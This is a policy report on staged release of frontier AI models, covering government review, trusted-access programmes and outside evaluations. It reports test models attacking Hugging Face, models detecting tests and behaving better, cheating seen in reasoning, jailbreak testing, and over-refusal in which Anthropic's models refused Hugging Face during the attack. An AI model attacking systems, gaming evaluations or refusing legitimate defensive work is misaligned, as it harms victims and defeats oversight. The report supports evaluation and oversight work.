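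Anthropic disputed the order, arguing that the reported bypass had not given anyone access to the dangerous abilities that set Mythos 5 apart. The company still strengthened Fable 5's safeguards in response. According to Anthropic, CAISI researchers tested the safeguards before and after the change and agreed they were extremely strong.

The company also objected that governments had no agreed standard for how serious a bypass must be before they act. It began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Under the proposal, the severity of a bypass would depend on how much new ability it gives an attacker, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to find and use.

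Anthropic did not object to government involvement in general, and called for strong regulation that would apply equally to all frontier developers. It also promised more cooperation than the executive order asks for. The order covers models with advanced cyber abilities, but Anthropic offered the government early access to any model that significantly advances abilities relevant to national security. It also promised to let officials test the safeguards and to provide staff and computing power for the work.

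### The GPT-5.6 preview

OpenAI was already discussing GPT-5.6 with the administration when Anthropic suspended Fable 5. The White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology then asked OpenAI to limit the model's initial release to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" abilities and they wanted to be sure its safeguards were adequate.

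The preview began on 26 June. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, report that OpenAI gave the government customers' names and received feedback on them. The Next Web's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* reports that the government individually approved about 20 partners. OpenAI wrote in its announcement only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government.

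OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, businesses and people defending computer systems. It accepted the limits because it thought they were the best way to reach a wider release within weeks. Sam Altman said in a memo to staff that OpenAI had told the government this was not its preferred long-term approach.

CAISI ran more tests during the preview, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. Late on 7 July, OpenAI announced that all three GPT-5.6 models would be widely available on 9 July. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) confirms the broad release that day, 13 days after the preview began. Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" after discussions with the administration, but did not list them.

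The request may have delayed the release by less than 13 days. OpenAI had planned about two more weeks of safeguard testing by human experts after 26 June. It also gave its own reason for a phased release, that tests could not capture every way people might use such a capable model. Without the request, OpenAI might have launched on 26 June and continued testing, or held a short preview anyway. Luna, the smallest model in the family, became generally available on the same day as Sol, so the preview did not change the order of public release.

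The government and its critics disagree about how much choice OpenAI had. When Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light", a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). But a source told Axios that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had spoken to Altman two days before the preview and wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved GPT-5.6. Lutnick's department had imposed the controls on Anthropic less than two weeks earlier, which may have made the request harder to refuse.

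Roytburg and Nolan quote two critics. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called the approach "effectively a backdoor licensing regime" built from existing legal powers. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said the country had had an informal licensing system since Mythos, without consistent rules or transparency. With no published criteria and no way to appeal, the government could favour some companies over others. The export order resembles licensing more than the GPT-5.6 request does, because Anthropic had to obey it. It is not publicly known what the government would have done if OpenAI had refused the request, so it is unclear whether the request also worked like a licence.

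### The review process since August

The agencies' 60 days ended on 1 August. Two days later, Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the administration had completed the voluntary framework. On 4 August, the administration reviewed the framework at the White House with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to it.

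The administration had still not published the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. As a result, the public and much of the industry did not know which models were covered or which partners would get early access. The executive order classifies the cyber benchmark but not the framework, so the administration could have published the framework and kept the tests secret.

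Keeping the tests secret makes it harder for developers to train models to pass them. But secrecy about the framework more clearly hurts smaller companies that were not at the meeting. They can ask the government whether a model is covered, but without the framework they cannot easily plan a release around the review.

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a separate set of voluntary commitments. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, give its title as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", which uses Trump's preferred term for AI in general. The companies promised stronger internal controls, outside audits and reviews by an independent committee of the board. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, points out that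 the White House announced no way to enforce it. Trump continued to oppose federal legislation, and Congress was deadlocked on the subject.

A new federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, began work in October and told AI companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines for the accord that the task force and the six companies agreed on in December. Each company has until the end of 2026 to set up its own safety monitoring team, choose an outside auditor and publish a timetable for technical safety controls. By the end of January 2027, it should have basic internal standards for those controls, and it will try to have independent board members check whether it is keeping its promises.

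The companies did not set a deadline for the auditors to finish their work. Unless they add one, a developer could meet every existing deadline and still release a model before an auditor has reported on it.

### Delays in the European Union and the United Kingdom

GovAI studied a longer-running cause of delay in *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*. Its researchers compared the US, EU and UK dates of 375 language model releases by four American companies up to May 2026. When a model came out later in Europe or not at all, they used public sources to judge the most likely reason.

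In the study, 11% of the releases were late or missing in the EU and 7% in the UK. That is about 41 and 26 releases, together nearly the study's total of 68 cases, so a model delayed in both places probably counts twice. Of the four companies, Meta had the highest rates, at about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK.

The researchers attributed 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation and nine mainly to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or limited language support, leaving three in neither group. Data protection law was the most common regulatory barrier, especially rules on training models with personal data. Products that handle images, sound or live video seemed to face more difficulty than text models.

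The EU and the UK have similar data protection laws, but the barriers appeared greater in the EU. GovAI thinks this is because EU regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applies to language models.

Public sources can be a poor guide to why a company delayed a product. A company may blame regulation when the product is not ready, or keep a legal problem private. GovAI calls its attributions tentative and says that regulation was not necessarily the only cause, even in the 56 cases attributed to it. But at least 22 of those attributions would have to be wrong before regulation no longer explained most of the cases overall.

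The study compares Europe with the United States, so it would also miss a delay if a company postponed a launch everywhere because of European law. A delay does not show that a regulator banned the product, because the company may have been waiting for legal advice or clearer guidance.

UK users never had to wait for the model that ranked highest on Epoch AI's capability index at the time, and EU users waited only once, for Claude 3 Opus on Anthropic's web app. Regional regulation is therefore a weak explanation for the belief that the largest model usually arrives late.

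Delays have also become less common. In the first five months of 2026, the four companies did not delay or withhold any publicly released model in the EU or the UK. But some of their models were available only to selected organisations, and the suspension of Fable 5 in June also affected Europe. GovAI suggests that US national security concerns may now be a greater obstacle to European access than regulation.

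### Legal duties before release

The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 both place duties on developers of frontier models, but neither requires them to get government permission before releasing a model. China's rules for AI services open to the public are closer to an approval system.

| Place | What the rules cover | Main duties before or at release |
|---|---|---|
| EU | General-purpose models, with extra duties above 10²⁵ FLOPs of training compute | Prepare technical documents, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data; above the threshold, also notify the Commission, test the model, and assess and reduce serious risks |
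| California | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOPs | Publish a transparency report before or when deploying the model; large developers must include a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks |
| China | Generative AI services for the public that could influence public opinion or mobilise people | Complete a security assessment and register the algorithm with the authorities |

The Chinese duties come from the country's 2023 interim measures on generative AI. They depend on the kind of service rather than the size of the model, so a chatbot built on a small model may have to meet them too.

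In the EU and California, the largest model in a family can face duties that the smaller ones do not. If a developer released two new models today, trained with as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B and 70B, only the larger would exceed the EU's compute threshold, and neither would exceed California's.

The extra duties do not necessarily delay the larger model. In the EU, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold, and it can learn this before training ends. The developer can also do much of the testing and paperwork while preparing the model for release.

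GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any release. But the Act's rules for general-purpose models applied only during the last ten months of the study, and the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026, after the study ended. Most US state laws on AI deal with narrower subjects, such as chatbots and automated decisions, according to Duball.

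## Choosing the first users and widening access

After its own tests and any government review, a developer chooses who uses the model first. Most developers start with people they know and can watch closely, then add larger groups they know less about. Anthropic released a public version nine weeks after giving outside organisations its first Mythos model, while OpenAI opened GPT-6 Astra to paying subscribers about a day after its first customers got access. Both companies gave security organisations access first, and critics have questioned how the companies choose these organisations.

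### The usual order of users

| Group | What the developer can learn | What should be true before the next group |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | How the model behaves on real work and long tasks | Staff can quickly detect and stop harmful actions by the model |
| Contracted testers | How experts get around the safeguards | The developer has fixed serious weaknesses or can catch people who use them |
| Vetted organisations | What the model can do on real systems, and which legitimate work the safeguards block | Partners have had time to act on their findings |
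| Business customers | Demand, reliability and running costs | The developer has enough chips and monitoring for many more accounts |
| Subscribers | How a large and varied public uses and misuses the model | People whose accounts the developer closes cannot easily return |
| Free users | How people behave when losing an account costs them nothing | The model is safe enough even if someone removes every safeguard |
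| Anyone who downloads the weights | What outsiders can do by changing the model | There is no later group, and the developer cannot withdraw the model |

Few releases include every step. DeepSeek published the V4 weights on the day it announced the family, and Anthropic opened Fable 5 to businesses and subscribers simultaneously. Neither Fable 5 nor Astra was available on a free plan at launch.

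The early steps help little if the developer cannot see what the model is doing. According to *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026), models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, and OpenAI did not find out until a week later.

Outside testers can show how hard the safeguards are to defeat. Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic offered rewards for finding a universal jailbreak, one that works on many kinds of request. Testers found none in more than 1,000 hours, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short trial. Anthropic thinks it probably can't prevent every such jailbreak, so it tries to make them slow and expensive enough that it can detect them before people use them widely.

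Early customers can better show whether the model is useful. The payments company Stripe told Anthropic that Fable 5 made a change across 50 million lines of code in a day, and that the work would have taken a team more than two months. But Anthropic chose which comments to publish, so readers cannot tell from them what a typical customer experienced.

### Project Glasswing and the public release

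Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but offered it only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme to find and fix flaws in important software. The launch partners were the technology companies Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA, Cisco and Broadcom, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase and the non-profit Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received the model, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

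Members could use it to search for flaws in their own software and in open-source software, examine programs without seeing the source code, and simulate attacks on their systems. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It asked members to tell each other what they learned where they could, and promised a public report within 90 days.

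On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, including providers of power, water and healthcare. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that a successful attack on any new member's software could be catastrophic, and that for most members it could affect more than 100 million people. Each organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before receiving access.

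Those requirements matter more as the group grows. Suppose each member has a one-in-a-thousand chance of letting an attacker use its account. The chance that at least one member does so is about 5% in a group of 50 and about 18% in a group of 200.

| Date in 2026 | How Anthropic widened access |
|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 organisations could use Mythos Preview |
| 2 June | About 150 more organisations could join them |
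| 9 June | The public could use Fable 5, and Glasswing members could use Mythos 5 |
| 21 August | Claude Enterprise customers could scan their code with Mythos 5 but not prompt it directly |
| 6 October | Security professionals could apply for Mythos 5.1 through a verification programme |
| November | Vetted security teams and life scientists could use Mythos 5.2 |

The US export order interrupted this sequence in June, when Anthropic suspended both new models.

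On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards robust enough for general access to Mythos-level abilities. It released Fable 5 to the public only a week later. Anthropic had said the hard part was making safeguards both strong and precise, and it seems to have launched sooner by accepting strong but imprecise ones.

Anthropic also planned to give different experts different versions. Glasswing members received Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity blocks. Selected biologists were to receive Fable 5 without the biology and chemistry blocks but with the cybersecurity blocks, so they could get help with a virus but not with hacking.

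### When Fable 5 passes a request to a weaker model

When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, the user sees a notice that Claude Opus 4.8 is answering instead. Opus 4.8 can handle most ordinary questions but lacks Fable 5's most dangerous abilities, so a user whose request is flagged by mistake usually gets a weaker answer rather than none.

At launch, Anthropic said that its classifiers flagged a request in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure does not show how often the classifiers were wrong, and Anthropic did not say in its launch announcement how many flagged sessions were harmful. Suppose people start a million sessions, of which 1,000 are harmful, and the classifiers flag 50,000, including all the harmful ones. Then 49,000 of the flagged sessions, or 98%, would be harmless.

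The safeguards also affected some users much more than others, which the average doesn't show. Fable 5 passed most biology and chemistry requests to the older Opus 4.8, so a biologist who chose Fable 5 would often get answers from Opus 4.8. Someone who used Fable 5 only for accounting might never notice the safeguards.

Longer tasks give more chances for a mistaken flag. If each request has a 0.1% chance of being flagged by mistake, a session of 10 requests has about a 1% chance of at least one such flag, and a session of 500 has a 39% chance. Yet Anthropic said Fable 5's advantage over its other models was largest on long, complex tasks.

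Dianne Na Penn of Anthropic acknowledged that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*. She expected fewer harmless requests to go to Opus 4.8 as testing continued. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that a later model, Opus 5, passes fewer cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 than Fable 5 does. Opus 5's safeguards first check the model's internal activity, then have a second model assess anything suspicious.

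Blocking too much can also hurt the people the safeguards are meant to protect. Forlini reports that Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models to respond to the July attack, but the models refused, so the company used an open Chinese model instead. A trusted access programme can prevent this only if the victim is already a member when the attack begins.

### The customer rollout of GPT-6 Astra

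OpenAI, which had given Astra its highest cybersecurity rating, began releasing the model on 3 September 2026 to selected organisations in its Daybreak cybersecurity programme. OpenAI said Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise customers and developers using its API would get it in the following days, but did not give an exact date.

Pro subscribers were especially angry. They pay more than other individual customers and were used to getting new models on launch day, according to Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Apologises For 'Messy' ChatGPT-6 Astra Rollout*. Altman apologised for the "messy" rollout and said he hoped people could use Astra over the weekend, but could not promise it.

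OpenAI compensated paying users with one reset of their usage limits for each day they waited, starting on 4 September. *奥尔特曼致歉“GPT-6 Astra AI上线混乱”* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, indicates that Altman had announced access for all the main paid plans by that evening in the United States.

Access still differed between plans and products. Notebookcheck reported that Plus subscribers could use Astra in ChatGPT Work and the programming tool Codex, while Pro subscribers could also use it in ordinary chats. Those chats were limited to 50 messages a week on the $100 plan and 200 on the $200 plan. Buying extra credits did not shorten the wait.

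Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) described the early access for businesses as a chance to deal with vulnerabilities. A day of early access is too short to find and fix many flaws, and most of the head start came from a separate restriction, which limited Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of "alpha testers", including the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI planned to extend these abilities to more defenders through its Daybreak Blue tier once it was confident in the safeguards.

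OpenAI could probably have given subscribers the restricted version on the first day without reducing the defenders' advantage. The extra day may have helped it check the safeguards or add capacity, but subscribers had little reason to expect the delay. OpenAI could have avoided much of the anger by explaining beforehand who would get access first and how long the others would likely wait.

OpenAI had already offered different versions of GPT-5.5 to different users. The AI Track's *OpenAI Launches Daybreak Cybersecurity Platform as a Rival to Mythos* describes the ordinary GPT-5.5 for general work, a version for verified defenders, and GPT-5.5-Cyber for specialised, authorised work. OpenAI similarly offered GPT-Rosalind, a life-science research model, to vetted organisations.

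A defender who joins a trusted access programme may not gain much freedom. In August, OpenAI tested how often three versions of GPT-5.6 responded to requests for advanced cybersecurity work. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), the ordinary Sol responded to 1.5%, the version in Daybreak Blue to 2%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber, available in the higher Daybreak Red tier, to 95%. Daybreak Blue removes OpenAI's separate cybersecurity filters, so the small difference between the first two suggests that Sol's training causes most of the refusals.

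### The case for giving defenders a head start

Attackers need only one exploitable flaw, while defenders have to find the flaw, write and test a fix, and get people to install it. If both groups receive a powerful model on the same day, the attackers may finish first. Giving defenders the model earlier lets them do some of this work before attackers have access to it.

Simon Willison accepted this argument on the day Anthropic announced Glasswing. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026), he noted that calling a model too dangerous to release is a good way to attract attention, but he thought the caution was justified here. He cited an Anthropic experiment on flaws in the Firefox browser, in which the older Opus 4.6 produced working exploits twice in several hundred attempts and Mythos Preview produced them 181 times.

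Willison also checked one of Anthropic's examples and found that the developers of the OpenBSD operating system had fixed a flaw in 27-year-old code on 25 March, matching Anthropic's account. This supports the claim about that flaw, but not the larger claim that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious ones.

Maintainers of Linux and the file-transfer tool curl had already noticed a rise in accurate security reports made with AI, which was further evidence that the problem was real. But many of those reports were probably made with publicly available models, so restricting Mythos Preview could delay only part of the risk.

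The head start was also likely to be short. On 2 June, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months and might release them without adequate safeguards. OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.6, a model with reportedly similar abilities, 24 days later. The preview suggested that competitors were catching up quickly, although OpenAI also restricted access, so it was not the release without adequate safeguards that Anthropic feared most.

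Some sceptics suspected other reasons for withholding Mythos Preview. A Reddit user quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* speculated that it might be very expensive to run and weak at other tasks. Fable 5's strong results two months later make general weakness an unlikely explanation, but cost could still have played a part.

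A more practical objection is that early access helps only if somebody can install the fixes. InfoQ also quotes a commenter who pointed to hundreds of millions of embedded computers that people cannot easily update. By June, Anthropic considered checking, reporting and fixing flaws a bigger obstacle than finding them. A longer head start would then mostly help organisations with enough engineers to check and fix the flaws they find.

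### The dispute over who gets access

The first Glasswing group consisted mainly of big technology and cloud companies and had no members from sectors such as power, water and healthcare, according to ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure*. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access.

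Anthropic has a good reason to start with companies such as Microsoft and groups such as the Linux Foundation, because fixing their software protects many people who never use the model. This argument is weaker for choosing particular security companies, such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell protection to customers and could gain an advantage over smaller competitors from early access.

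In August, Anthropic responded to demand for wider access by letting more organisations use Mythos 5 through security tools. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that a user might receive a suggested patch but be unable to ask the model for an attack. Anthropic also promised $35 million in credits for securing open-source software. These measures can help organisations that would never qualify for direct access, but they may also bring more business to the security companies that already have that access.

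Another complaint was secrecy. Dastin (2026) reported for Reuters that Anthropic declined to name the organisations it added in June, though a spokesperson said they included government bodies. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency had received access. OpenAI also declined to name Astra's alpha testers. Naming users could help attackers choose targets, but outsiders can't judge whether the companies selected users fairly without knowing who they are.

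Anthropic published much clearer criteria on 6 October, when it expanded its Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers:

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Limit on approved users | Target review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Investigating attacks, studying malware and confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
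| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks to test security, including writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, but reviews were taking longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

An independent researcher can now qualify for Defense Access with a paid plan and government identification. Red Team Access is harder for small firms to get. A testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof needs at least two certified testers, a year-old business registration and evidence of recent work. These rules help Anthropic distinguish professionals from attackers, but they also exclude new firms and skilled people who work alone.

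Although Anthropic publishes its criteria, it can narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Rejected applicants can apply again after seven days. Anthropic reviews Specialized Access applications with the US government, so a power company in another country may depend partly on American officials for permission to test its own systems with the model.

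Axios argues that selective access makes AI companies a new centre of power in cybersecurity and lets them earn money from capabilities they consider too dangerous to release to everyone. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body with members from government and business might eventually run large cybersecurity projects of this kind. Such a body could reduce the conflict of interest, but in October Anthropic was still deciding on applications itself, with US government involvement in the highest tier.

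### Conditions for widening access

Before adding a group of users, a developer should be able to answer yes to these questions:

1. **Has it tested the version that the new users will receive?** Results from a model with strict filters say little about a version for defenders that removes them.
2. **Has it fixed the serious bypasses it knows about?** For any that remain, it should be able to detect use before much harm occurs.
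3. **Does it know whom the safeguards wrongly block?** It should measure this separately for security workers, biologists and people running long tasks, because an average over all sessions can hide their problems.
4. **Can it monitor the extra accounts and stop misuse quickly?** It should also be able to remove one user or group without shutting out everyone else.
5. **Have the earlier users had time to act on their findings?** If fixes are the bottleneck, the developer should provide help with them, and it should shorten the wait if a similar model becomes public without safeguards.
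6. **Does it have enough computing capacity?** Otherwise, it may have to reduce access again soon after the launch.
7. **Has it published the order, the criteria and an expected date?** If it cannot give a date, it should say what has to happen first.
8. **Can it reverse the decision?** Before publishing weights, it should assume that someone will remove every safeguard and that nobody will be able to recall the model.

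## Giving outside evaluators and researchers time with the model

Outside evaluators often receive a frontier model before customers do, but they may have only a few weeks with it, and the developer may control part of what they publish. Academic and independent researchers usually wait for general availability. By then, the developer may already be preparing a replacement. The developer's filters may also send some of the researchers' questions to an older model.

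### The terms of a pre-release test

The value of a pre-release evaluation depends on which version the evaluator receives, how long they have it, what access they get, and who decides what the public can read.

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training, and a later checkpoint can behave differently from an earlier one. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, received an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 in February 2025, so its results did not necessarily apply to the model that OpenAI released a week later. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside testers of its o3 model had received early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates.

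Safeguards also change what a test can show. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR (2026) the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual refusals. Testing the final checkpoint shows what an ordinary customer could get the model to do, while testing the railfree version shows what someone could do after getting around the safeguards.

METR had one week with GPT-4.5 before its release and four weeks with GPT-5. Evaluators need time to connect a model to their software, run long tasks, read the transcripts and check surprising results. If an evaluator with one week finds something odd on the fifth day, it has two days left to find out whether the model or a mistake in the test caused it.

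Access can include the model's reasoning and help from the developer, as well as permission to send questions. For Sol, METR could read the raw chain of thought, the text the model writes while working out an answer. This text can reveal that a model cheated on a task or recognised that it was being tested. OpenAI also answered questions about its safety claims and gave METR a guide to running Sol in OpenAI's programming software. METR still warned that its main measurement, the length of the software tasks Sol could complete, depended heavily on how it treated some of the results.

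METR did this work under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR disclosed both conditions, but readers cannot tell whether OpenAI would have approved a much less favourable post.

Some outside evaluators review a developer's evidence instead of running new tests. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared unredacted drafts and answered further questions about Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists Apollo's own tests of whether models deceive their developers or secretly pursue other goals.

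Government testers sometimes receive material that other outsiders do not. OpenAI said in September 2025 that it had given the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) versions of its models without some safeguards and let it read the reasoning of a safety monitor. The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in the biological safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. CAISI, its US counterpart, found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent and combined them into an attack that worked about half the time.

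| Release and evaluator | Version and access | Timing | Who published the result | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5: METR | An earlier checkpoint and some technical background | From one week before release | METR and OpenAI | Did not cover the final version |
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1: METR | Anthropic's unredacted drafts and other private evidence | After release | METR | Reviewed Anthropic's case about sabotage |
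| ChatGPT Agent: CAISI | The released system, after early access | From July 2025 | OpenAI | Concerned security flaws |
| GPT-5: METR | The model before its release | From four weeks before release | METR | Did not assess alignment, misuse, weapons or persuasion |
| Claude Opus 4.6: METR | Anthropic's unredacted report and other material | After release | METR | Reviewed Anthropic's case about sabotage |
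| Claude Fable 5: UK AISI | The model's safeguards | A short trial before launch | Anthropic | Too short to show what a longer attack would achieve |
| Claude Fable 5: CAISI | The safeguards before and after Anthropic changed them | Complete by 30 June 2026, three weeks after launch | Anthropic | Anthropic reported only an overall judgement |
| GPT-5.6 Sol: METR | Final and railfree versions, with raw reasoning | Results out on the day the limited preview began | METR, with OpenAI's approval | Main measurement covered only software tasks |
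| GPT-5.6 Sol: Apollo Research | Sol and pre-release checkpoints | Results out on the day of general availability | OpenAI and Apollo Research | Covered deception, scheming and sabotage |

These checks are hard to compare because the evaluators had different material and looked for different things. A developer can truthfully say that outsiders tested its model even if none of them examined the risk a particular reader worries about. OpenAI tries to cover more risks by hiring several specialists. For GPT-5, it arranged outside tests of hacking, deception, long unsupervised tasks and the planning of laboratory work.

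A review of documents can find mistakes that a test of the model would miss. In May 2026, METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the evidence was a survey of Anthropic's staff. METR criticised its small sample and wording, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but only because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, and would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's report alone.

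### Internal use before outside testing

A developer's staff may use a model for weeks before any outsider tests it. They use it to write code, run experiments and sometimes help train other models, so it needs access to company systems. Testing the final version shortly before release can show whether customers should have the model, but it comes too late to prevent harm during this internal use.

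System cards published with a release inform customers in time, but the public reads about the risks of internal use only after that use has begun. Anthropic's staff, for example, had used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company published the model's system card on 7 April 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) came out on 26 June, the day selected partners got the models.

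In July 2026, models that OpenAI was still testing attacked Hugging Face, which showed that the danger is real. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a test of the final checkpoint could not have caught this behaviour, because it arose much earlier in development. It adds that safety depends partly on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place where staff use a model. An evaluator who receives only the model cannot check these procedures.

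Some models can also detect a test and behave better during it. Watching a model do ordinary work inside a company could reveal behaviour that a test would miss, although the model might detect the monitoring there too.

Restricting a model to internal use reduces deliberate misuse, because the developer knows all the users and can stop them quickly, but it does less to prevent harmful actions by the model itself. Requiring an outside test before any internal use would be difficult, since developers produce many checkpoints and need to use them to learn what they can do. A more practical rule might require outside review before a model gets access to important systems or works for long periods without supervision.

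METR has tried reviewing whole companies on a regular schedule. METR (2025) announced the plan after testing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before its November release. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a trial in early 2026. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw reasoning. The assessment ran from 16 February to 16 March, so it did not depend on any one company's launch date.

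A regular review can still reach the public late. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for automated research. METR published this on 5 November, 113 days after 15 July. The finding could still inform later decisions, but it came too late to warn the public while those models were new.

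### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman of OpenAI promised them "employee-like access". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that in private talks, both companies then sought considerable control over publication. They feared that evaluators could reveal trade secrets or carry them to a rival. One proposal was for company staff to watch the evaluators work.

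Anthropic announced its arrangement on 15 October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees would work in Anthropic's offices, using company equipment and internal tools. Under the terms in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, but gave its other evaluators less access and weaker rights to publish.

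Three weeks later, METR published its first detailed assessment under these terms, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers advance faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and to list the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

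The older *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR. Its terms were worse because Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review, but Anthropic removed nothing. However, the three reviewers relied only on the internal version of the report, while METR's embedded staff saw much more. Giving evaluators more access can make their conclusions both better informed and harder for readers to check.

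OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The agreements cover different subjects and have different limits.

| Assessor | What it will examine | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Needs OpenAI's confirmation to publish what employees say, unless it can establish the point independently |
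| METR | Harmful behaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The first phase covers only that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Cannot publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish findings |

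The scopes for METR and Goodfire come from passages of the announcement that the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes its project as four months of work by a team of six. Transluce planned to spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce's staff can read raw reasoning, many transcripts from earlier training and test runs, and answers from at least one internal-only model. OpenAI must approve the staff and decides on requests for more access. Transluce accepts no payment, although OpenAI supplies the computing power and workspace.

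The ban on publishing results about internal-only models matters most for staged release because it covers the period when employees have a model that the public cannot examine. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's complete findings, so it could act on a problem, but the public version can include only findings about released models.

OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. If a delay lasts beyond a model's launch, customers can't read the findings before deciding whether to use it.

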